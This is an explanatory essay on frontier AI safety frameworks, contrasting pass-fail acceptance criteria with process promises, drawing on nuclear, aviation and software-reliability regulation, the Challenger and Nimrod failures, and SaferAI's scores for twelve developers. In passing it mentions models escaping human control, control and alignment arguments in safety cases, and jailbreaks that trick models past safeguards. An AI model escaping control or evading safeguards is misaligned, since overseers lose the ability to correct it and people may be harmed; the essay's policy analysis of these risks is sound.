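# Pass-fail acceptance criteria and process promises in frontier AI safety frameworks

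## What separates a pass-fail criterion from a process promise

A safety framework is a document setting out how an AI developer identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research non-profit, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first framework came out in September of that year. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers have published one.

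Developers write down their safety commitments in advance because they may not be able to learn from accidents over decades, as older dangerous industries did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, gives several reasons: some of the harms could be irreversible, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has built safeguards against them, and competition rewards speed. Advance commitments also give a developer's staff, regulators and the public something to compare its later decisions with. Developers also face outside pressure, since companies have promised governments that they will publish frameworks, and European and Californian law now attaches duties to them.

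How far anyone can check a developer's decisions against its safety framework depends on how the framework is worded. A pass-fail acceptance criterion is a condition that a model or its safeguards must meet before the developer proceeds, stated specifically enough that evidence could show a failure. A process promise commits the developer to an activity, such as testing, consulting or publishing, without specifying what result would make the developer stop. Most frameworks contain process promises that look like pass-fail criteria.

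### What the companies promised at Seoul

Most frameworks respond to a promise made on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to the news service MLex (2025). Each of the original companies promised to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris, but not all did. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

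*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, reproduced in full by the archive AGORA (2024), has companies set thresholds in its second paragraph at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies also explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close a model is to a threshold. Under the fourth paragraph, a company develops or deploys a model further only if it assesses that residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A closing note requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

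This commitment is worded as a promise about an outcome, with a strict consequence attached, but each company chooses its own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether it has stayed below them. Companies can also base a threshold on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of deployment.

That last freedom causes a difficulty. Many safeguards, such as monitoring, user checks, and locks on the model's weights, reduce the risk from a model without changing its abilities. If a company defines its threshold as a level of ability, keeping residual risk "below the threshold" has no clear meaning, because the threshold is not a level of risk.

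At the same summit, twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, as the UK government reported in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). After the Paris summit, the open questions listed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI site, still included how to measure each type of threshold and what to do when a model crosses one.

### Capability thresholds and risk tolerances

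A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers further safeguards or review. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, excerpted by METR, set one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crosses this threshold needs stronger protection, but the threshold doesn't specify how much risk may remain afterwards.

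A risk tolerance fills that gap. It is the most risk a developer will accept, ideally given as a severity of harm and a probability over a period. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such limits risk thresholds and consider them more principled than capability thresholds. In their example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause some amount *X* of economic damage must not rise by more than *Y* percentage points. A developer has to specify both *X* and *Y*. OpenAI's 2025 framework described severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it gave no probability that OpenAI would accept. The description therefore doesn't distinguish a one in ten chance of such harm from a one in a million chance.

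The cybercrime example limits an increase, so it is a limit on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to existing risk, which includes the risk from competitors' models. This is fair to a developer whose model changes little, but if every company releases an equally dangerous model, each one's addition looks small. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

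The safeguard threshold sits between the capability threshold and the risk tolerance. It is the level of effectiveness that safeguards must reach once a model has crossed a capability threshold. SaferAI calls the measure of danger a "key risk indicator" and the measure of safeguards a "key control indicator", and links them in an if-then rule. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding level. Stelling and colleagues want developers to justify each pair of levels with a model of how the harm would occur, showing that the safeguards keep residual risk below the tolerance. A developer that states no tolerance still implicitly accepts some risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders then have little to examine.

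### Four parts of a complete criterion

The frameworks are easier to compare with a test in hand. The one used here is a working test made for the comparisons in the sections that follow, and does not come from a standard or from any developer's text. A complete pass-fail criterion has four parts:

- a quantity, such as the yearly probability of a given harm, or the share of attacks that get past a safeguard;
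- a limit on that quantity;
- a way of measuring it, with a named judge;
- a consequence if the model or its safeguards fail.

A pass-fail limit has to be set before the measurement, because a developer that decides what is acceptable after seeing the results can always find that it has passed. In established risk management, an organisation usually sets its criteria for acceptable risk while planning, then identifies and analyses the risks, and only then compares the results with the criteria (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

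It matters who judges whether a criterion has been met, because the developer has a stake in the answer. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) says that outsiders should be able to verify a good threshold and governments should be able to enforce it. It also warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework names a judge who is hardly independent, since the chief executive or a person he designates makes all final decisions, including whether to accept residual risk.

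Consequences are the easiest part of a pass-fail criterion to find. METR counts nine of twelve frameworks that set conditions for halting deployment and eight that set conditions for halting development. Its count does not measure how firm those conditions are.

A sentence in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework comes close to being a pass-fail criterion but doesn't set a limit. The company releases a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate. (A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use.) The case is adequate if the evidence suggests that safeguards have brought the increase in the likelihood of severe harm down to an acceptable level. This specifies a quantity to assess, a consequence if the case is inadequate (no release),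 and a judge, though not by name. But because the framework doesn't define an acceptable level, two reviewers could agree on every estimate in the safety case and still have no way to settle whether it passes.

### Outcome or process, definite or discretionary

Complaints about safety frameworks often mix two separate questions: whether the developer promises an outcome or a process, and whether it binds itself or keeps a choice. The second usually depends on wording, with "will" and "must" on one side and "may" and "as appropriate" on the other. Four promises from 2025 frameworks, all quoted by METR and Stelling and colleagues, show that the answers vary independently.

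| | Definite | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | G42, an Emirati company: if a model cannot reach the required security level, further development of its capabilities must pause | xAI: it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" |
| **Process** | G42: internal reports on capability tests at least once every six months | Google DeepMind: safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |

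Changing "may" to "will" makes a developer's promise firmer but does not turn it into a pass-fail criterion. "We will write a safety case before every release" is a firm commitment, yet it specifies no result that would prevent a release. A precise numerical limit also does little if the developer says only that it "may" act on it.

Process promises are often easier to check than pass-fail criteria. If a developer promises to publish a risk report every six months, anyone can tell whether it has. G42's reports go to its own governance board and executives, so only insiders can check that promise, though they can do so easily. People can also notice when a developer breaks a process promise, because the promised document is missing. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document for test results, after committing in its framework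 to share such results.

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". This is a definite commitment to an outcome, but it is almost impossible for an outsider to show that OpenAI has broken it, because OpenAI decides what is sufficient. "Acceptable risk" has the same defect when it is used without a figure or a concrete description. The problem also affects audits. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provided for roughly annual third-party reviews, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. A reviewer can do that job well without ever assessing whether the model was safe enough.

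Process promises still have value. To make a safety case, a developer has to put its reasoning on paper, where colleagues can challenge it. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as giving flexibility while the understanding of frontier risk is still "nascent and evolving", and Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty. A number set too early could be badly wrong. But a developer that relies on this defence is only explaining why it still lacks a pass-fail criterion.

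### An invented example

Suppose a developer's risk team estimates that releasing a new model carries a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills more than 1,000 people. The developer's framework prohibits release if the risk of harm on that scale exceeds 1 in 10,000 per year, and it names an outside assessor who must approve the estimate. The estimate is five times the limit, so the developer must not release the model unless it finds safeguards that cut the risk by at least 80 per cent and the assessor agrees that they do. If it releases the model anyway, anyone who has seen the estimate can show that it violated its framework.

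A developer with the same model and the same risk estimate might instead have promised to write a safety case and consult outside experts before release. In the safety case, it puts the risk at 1 in 2,000 and argues that the benefits justify it. Four of the five experts it consults advise against release, but it releases the model anyway. The developer has kept its promise, as it would have if it had held the model back, so even a critic with access to every internal document could call the release reckless but not a breach.

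Applying a numerical limit still requires judgement. A second team with different assumptions might estimate the risk at 1 in 20,000, half the limit, and the same model would pass. There is no record of past AI disasters to check either estimate against, and a company eager to release will find the lower one more persuasive. So the rule also has to specify whose estimate counts, and whether the developer compares the limit with its best guess or with the pessimistic end of its range. But the limit does shift the dispute from whether the company feels comfortable to whether an estimate is right, a question that evidence can inform.

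### When a model is no longer too weak to be dangerous

For the first generations of frontier models the missing limit cost little. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments on which safety cases for frontier AI typically rest. An inability argument holds that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A control argument holds that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has it. An alignment argument holds that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the risk from that route is low under almost any tolerance, and nobody needs to know exactly what the tolerance is. A capability threshold then works very nearly as a pass-fail criterion: the model tests below the line and the developer goes ahead. (The line may be in the wrong place, or the tests may miss what the model can do, but at least there is a line.)

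This argument stops holding as models improve. In a submission to the US government, MIRI (2024), a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI, noted that many experts expected future systems to be much more capable, which would remove the justification for considering them safe. By the spring of 2025, developers were reporting this change in their own documents. Google reported that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early warning threshold for cyberattack capability. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* cites this case alongside similar news from Anthropic.

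Past that point the case for release rests largely on how good the safeguards are, and someone has to decide how good they must be. Measuring the safeguards is not enough to settle this, as some more invented figures show. Suppose malicious users make *N* serious attempts a year to get weapons advice from a model, a fraction *b* of the attempts gets past the safeguards, and a fraction *q* of those successes ends in a disaster. The yearly chance of a disaster is roughly *N* × *b* × *q* when that product is small. With 1,000 attempts, safeguards that fail 1 per cent of the time, and 1 success in 1,000 ending in disaster, the chance is about 1 in 100 per year, a hundred times the earlier limit of 1 in 10,000. To meet that limit, the failure rate would have to fall to 0.01 per cent.

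A developer needs a risk tolerance to turn "strong safeguards" into a maximum failure rate. Without one, whoever signs off the release has only their own judgement for choosing between 0.01, 1 and 10 per cent. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that commits to a measurable safeguard threshold, such as a cap on the success rate of jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. OpenAI came close in version 2 of its framework, where it promised to identify a way to measure each safeguard's efficacy and a threshold for it. That is a process promise because OpenAI can choose the figure later.

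## Nuclear power and aviation: numerical limits and their boundaries

Nuclear and aviation regulators have used published risk figures for decades, and Ziosi and colleagues point to two recent proposals for managing AI risk that borrow methods from both industries. Some of these figures are much more binding than others. An American reactor can keep running if it misses its safety goal, but an airliner should not be certified if its systems miss theirs. British nuclear operators must keep reducing risk even after they meet the limit. Aviation authorities abandoned failure rates for software and check the development process instead.

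### The American safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public from reactors without defining it. Engineers could not yet calculate the risk of a whole plant, so they designed against a set of pessimistic hypothetical accidents, and nobody quantified the remaining risk. Hossein Nourbakhsh dates the first method for calculating a whole plant's risk to 1975 in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee of reactor experts pressed for numerical goals, and the commissioners adopted a policy statement in August 1986.

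The statement has two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or below that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives show whether plants achieve this:

- For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
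- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

The NRC's commissioners set the limits at 0.1 per cent of background risk, which they considered low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry. They added that a risk above 0.1 per cent would not necessarily be significant. Industry guidance for new reactor designs, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, converts the limits into yearly probabilities of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer. These figures imply yearly background risks of about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500.

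To estimate a neighbour's chance of dying, analysts need to model weather, evacuation and radiation doses. The NRC therefore also uses figures for earlier stages of an accident. The frequency of core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and the frequency of a large early release of radiation below 1 in 100,000. At a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000, a hundred reactors would have about one core damage accident a century.

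A third figure, which failed, was the 1986 statement's proposal that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The statement didn't define "large". NRC staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. The commissioners let them stop. The replacement, a large *early* release, has a more usable meaning: a significant, unmitigated release before people nearby can evacuate effectively.

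### How analysts estimate a reactor's risk

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a plant will suffer each kind of accident, based on the ways its parts and operators can fail. Analysts first estimate the frequency of initiating events, such as a burst pipe, a fire or a loss of grid power. In the invented example below, a plant loses grid power once every 20 years, or 0.05 times per year.

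An event tree maps what could happen after an initial failure, such as a loss of grid power. It branches at each safety function, depending on whether the function works. In this example, the emergency diesel generators either start or don't. If they don't, the core overheats unless the crew restores power in time. Every path ends in a safe shutdown or in core damage.

Fault trees supply the probabilities at the branches. Here the analysts start from a failure and work backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Suppose the plant has two generators, either of which is sufficient, and each fails to start 2 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. But contaminated fuel could stop both at once, and the analysts put the chance of such a shared cause at 0.001. Together that makes about 0.0014.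 If the crew fails to restore power in time in 20 per cent of cases, this path leads to core damage with a frequency of

0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.2 = 0.000014 per year, or about 1 in 71,000.

The analysts then add up all the paths that end in core damage. If the others contribute 0.000046, the total is 0.00006, or 6 in 100,000, which is below the NRC's figure of 1 in 10,000. A further set of trees covers the containment building. If one core damage accident in ten causes a large early release, the frequency of such releases is 6 in a million, which is also below the figure for such releases. A full assessment also estimates the doses that people nearby would receive and compares their risk of death with the 0.1 per cent objectives.

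More than two-thirds of the generator failure probability in this example comes from the shared cause, for which plants usually have little data. An analyst who overlooked the shared cause would put the path at 4 in a million instead of 14. Such errors are one reason to distrust very small totals. In its study of five American plants, the NRC advised caution about core damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000 because of remaining uncertainties. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, points to Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, then recalculated the ratio as two.

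A risk assessment can be useful even when nobody trusts its estimate of total risk. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985) reported that each plant-specific assessment so far had exposed weaknesses unique to that plant, which operators could generally fix with cheap changes to procedures or minor changes to the design. The NRC required an assessment for every new design, as a complement to conventional engineering analysis.

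### What happens when a reactor misses the goal

Missing a safety goal does not by itself close a reactor or block its licence. The 1986 statement allowed the goals to be one factor in a licensing decision, but never the sole basis. In 1990 the commissioners ruled out using the numerical objectives as licensing standards because the estimates were too uncertain. The plants whose assessments they had sampled did better than the health objectives, so they were not excusing plants that had failed. NRC staff later wrote that the policy statement ["was not a regulation"](#).

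 The same NRC staff paper credits the statement with real influence all the same, chiefly on the agency's rules for ordering safety upgrades.

Operators must by law comply with the NRC's detailed regulations, and the NRC presumes that a plant which complies is adequately safe. The advisory committee wanted to use the goals to test the regulations. If plants that complied turned out riskier than the goals allowed, the regulations were too weak. The committee's first proposal, in 1980, had been closer to a pass-fail criterion because it gave each risk two numbers, a goal and a higher level that would be unacceptable. The commissioners adopted goals without the upper level.

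The figures matter more in decisions about changing a plant. If the NRC wants to order an upgrade beyond adequate protection, it must show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. Reducing core damage frequency by 1 in 10,000 per year or more clearly counts as substantial. For changes requested by operators, the NRC follows *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). It will consider a change that adds less than 1 in a million per year to the core damage frequency, usually without asking for the plant's total. If the increase is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year, the operator must reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 per year. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. The limits for large early releases are ten times lower.

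Suppose the operator in the example wants to service its generators less often, which would raise one generator's chance of failing to start from 2 to 3 per cent. The chance that both fail independently would rise from 0.0004 to 0.0006, adding 2 in a million per year to the core damage frequency. This increase falls in the middle band, and since the plant's total is only about 6 in 100,000, the NRC would consider the request. It would also check that the plant kept enough backup systems and safety margin.

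The NRC leaves the lines between these bands "intentionally blurry", in its words, to preserve its discretion. It is stricter where operators, who have a stake in the answer, approve their own changes. An operator whose figures exceed the guidelines may not treat them as met and must bring the case to the NRC.

Under Part 53, a licensing route for new reactors that the NRC completed in 2026, applicants propose their own overall risk measures and targets, as Mondaq reports. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule for not giving "safe enough" a single clear definition. Part 53 also sets a hard limit on radiation dose. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), the calculated dose in a design-basis accident, one the plant must be designed to withstand, may not exceed 25 rem over two hours at the points the rule specifies. An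 applicant can check compliance with this limit without first agreeing with the NRC on how likely every accident is.

### The British limits and the duty beneath them

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set upper limits on the yearly risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom someone else imposes it, is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and the HSE does not usually require further action to reduce it. The HSE also suggests treating the risk of a single event that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year.

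A risk between the upper and lower figures is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable. The test comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose a guard rail would cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 100 workers over 20 years. On average it would prevent 0.2 deaths. At the HSE's 2001 benchmark of about £1 million per death prevented, that benefit is worth £200,000. If a cost became "grossly disproportionate" above three times the benefit, the operator would have to install the rail at any price up to £600,000. The law doesn't fix the multiple, however, so it remains a matter of judgement even when everyone accepts the risk estimate.

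The British limit for the public is 200 times the American objective for prompt death, but it is the highest risk the regulator will normally tolerate, whereas the American figure is an aspiration. The HSE also describes its figures as guidelines. The law instead requires operators to do what is reasonably practicable, and an operator that is prosecuted has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

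American nuclear regulation similarly requires operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing this duty with a "graded approach to dose management", after President Trump ordered the agency to consider fixed limits. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the NRC rejected a purely "go/no-go" system because the evidence does not support any dose below which radiation is categorically safe. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal made the rules clearer without lowering safety standards. In The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that it would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money. They disagree largely about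 how much effort an operator should have to put into reducing doses that are already under the limit.

### One in a billion flight hours

American and European rules for large aircraft require catastrophic failure conditions, which would typically kill many people and destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". Official guidance interprets this as an average probability of about 1 in a billion or less per flight hour. Such a failure should never happen in the combined service life of all aircraft of one type.

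The authorities derived the figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, a round number chosen for convenience, and divided this rate equally among them, which gives one per billion flight hours for each.

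A manufacturer uses fault trees, much like those for a reactor, to show compliance, and the aircraft gets no type certificate without a finding of compliance. This is close to a complete pass-fail criterion, with a quantity, a limit, a method, a judge and a consequence. But the binding rule uses the words "extremely improbable", and the number appears only in guidance, which leaves room for engineering judgement. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be, which protects passengers if the calculation is wrong.

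### How much testing a failure rate requires

Engineers can multiply the failure rates of pumps and generators because they have records of many similar parts wearing out. A new piece of software has no such record, so the obvious alternative is to run it many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

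(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 20 therefore needs 59 trials without a failure (the shortcut gives 60). For 1 in 10,000, the limit set for the safeguards in the earlier invented example, the tester needs 29,956, and for 1 in a billion, about 3 billion. One failure raises the required number of trials by more than half, because the bound becomes roughly 4.7/*n*.

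If each trial is an hour of operation, 3 billion trials take about 342,000 years, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running in parallel. Any software change that could affect failures undermines the earlier count. The trials also have to resemble real use, so the bound offers little protection against someone who deliberately searches for inputs that cause failures.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and examined two ways around it. One was to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, but they found that this also needed an impractical amount of testing. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, they fail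 together only once in 10 billion hours. But testers would need enormous numbers of trials to show that such rare failures are independent, and there was already evidence that they might not be. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. As with contaminated fuel, the backups can fail together, but software has no equivalent of a fuel tank to inspect for the shared cause.

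Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). An observer who starts with no particular belief about a program's failure rate, and then watches it run for *t* hours without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running another *t* hours without failing. An observer could be confident in a failure rate of one in a billion after a feasible test only if they were nearly that confident before it.

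### Why aviation certifies software by its development process

Aviation authorities accept that they cannot measure software against the one-in-a-billion figure. They rely instead on DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by RTCA, an American standards body. The worse the possible effect of a software error, the more objectives the developer must meet.

| Worst effect of a failure | Guidance figure per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
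|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |

DO-178C's objectives cover planning, requirements, code reviews, testing and record-keeping. At Level A, someone other than the author has to verify 30 of them. Developers must also show that their tests exercise every condition in the program's decisions and that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This requirement is pass-fail, and the certifying authority can refuse approval if the tests don't meet it. DO-178C is a process standard, but many of its steps have pass-fail criteria, which makes it much stricter than a promise to test and consult.

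Nobody can convert Level A into a failure rate, and the standard contains no claim to the contrary. The case for Level A is based on engineering judgement and a good service record. It also depends on correct requirements, because careful coding cannot fix a faulty specification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software acted, as specified, on readings from a single sensor, which was faulty.

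### Challenger: a number with no evidence behind it

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the investigating commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

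The record of other rockets did not support management's figure. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25, and thought that special care might bring the rate to 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They had inferred the number from how safe the shuttle needed to be. The shuttle had also flown too few times to test the figure. By the 3/*n* rule, its 24 successful missions before *Challenger* showed only that the failure rate was probably below about 1 in 8. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or roughly 1 in 68.

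On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the seals, in one case to a depth of a third of the radius. NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the damage was evidence that something was wrong. A low official estimate of the risk made it easier to see such damage as reassuring.

### Nimrod: a safety case that became paperwork

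A British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's design created this danger, and a recent safety case was meant to find such dangers. BAE Systems had prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

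Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. BAE Systems had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's project team did not scrutinise the work properly, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

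The organisations had a safety case, an independent adviser and a formal sign-off, which on paper is most of what a process promise would require. But nobody had made the sign-off depend on closing the serious hazards, so the unfinished analysis passed. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written with the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that their authors would start by looking for what could go wrong.

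## SaferAI's assessment of twelve safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues searched the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers for risk figures like the public ones that reactors and airliners are supposed to meet. They found that none of the frameworks states how likely a given amount of harm may be before the developer holds a model back. The study covers Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study, has been rating companies' risk management since 2024.

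### How the scoring works

The researchers scored each company's framework against 65 criteria, giving 780 scores in total. For each score they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a reader who disagrees can see where. The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. A company gets 0 if it doesn't mention the subject, 25 if it covers it partly and with little detail, and 100 if it meets the highest possible standard. Commitments worded as "we may" score lower than those worded as "we will".

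The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards and security, and governance. Setting a risk tolerance makes up 35 per cent of the second group, or just under 9 per cent of the overall score. Numerical limits on safeguards against misuse are worth less than 1 per cent. A company can therefore rank high without stating any limit on risk. Anthropic does so, coming first overall with 34 per cent but scoring only 7 per cent on tolerance. The scores on individual criteria are therefore more informative about pass-fail criteria than the ranking is.

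### The scheme behind the criteria

SaferAI took its criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), in which Siméon Campos and colleagues adapted practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. Their scheme begins with a risk tolerance. The study's glossary gives the example of a less than 1 per cent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. A company may also express its tolerance by describing a disaster in words and putting a probability on it.

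Nobody can observe a yearly chance of damage before releasing a model, so the company relies on pairs of key risk indicators and key control indicators. The risk indicator is usually the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, though it can also be something outside the company, such as how often criminals succeed with AI-assisted cyberattacks. Campos and colleagues want control indicators for three kinds of protection:

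- containment, which is the security that stops people stealing the model;
- deployment measures, which stop users misusing it;
- assurance processes, which provide evidence that a model with dangerous abilities will not cause harm by its own actions.

In a hypothetical case, a company adopts the glossary's tolerance for cyberattacks. Its analysts estimate that a model able to complete a certain set of professional hacking tasks would, without safeguards, create a 20 per cent yearly chance of damage on that scale. If the risk falls in proportion to the malicious requests that get through, safeguards must stop 95 per cent of them to reduce the chance to 1 per cent. The company wants a safety margin of two, so it requires 97.5 per cent. The threshold on the risk indicator is completing the hacking tasks, and the threshold on the control indicator is stopping 97.5 per cent of malicious requests.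 If the safeguards can't reach that level, the company pauses.

With a tolerance of 10 per cent and no margin, the same analysts assessing the same model would ask for safeguards that stop only half of the malicious requests.

### What the companies state about acceptable risk

Overall scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. Meta scores highest on setting a tolerance, with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. The other nine companies score below 10.

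| Company | Overall score | Setting a tolerance | Tolerance described in words | Tolerance with a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 50% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 75% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 50% | 0% |
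| Nvidia | 16% | 3% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 25% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 10% | 0% |

The last two columns cover two of the three criteria for defining a tolerance. The third requires numbers for both severity and probability, and all twelve companies score zero on it. The three criteria are weighted equally and make up 80 per cent of the tolerance score. The remaining 20 per cent is for the process a company used to set its tolerance.

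Meta earned its 75 per cent by listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. Its 10 per cent for probability is generous, because it had only expressed a hope that publishing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. OpenAI and Magic received the same credit for putting rough numbers on what counts as severe harm, although neither gave a probability for such harm.

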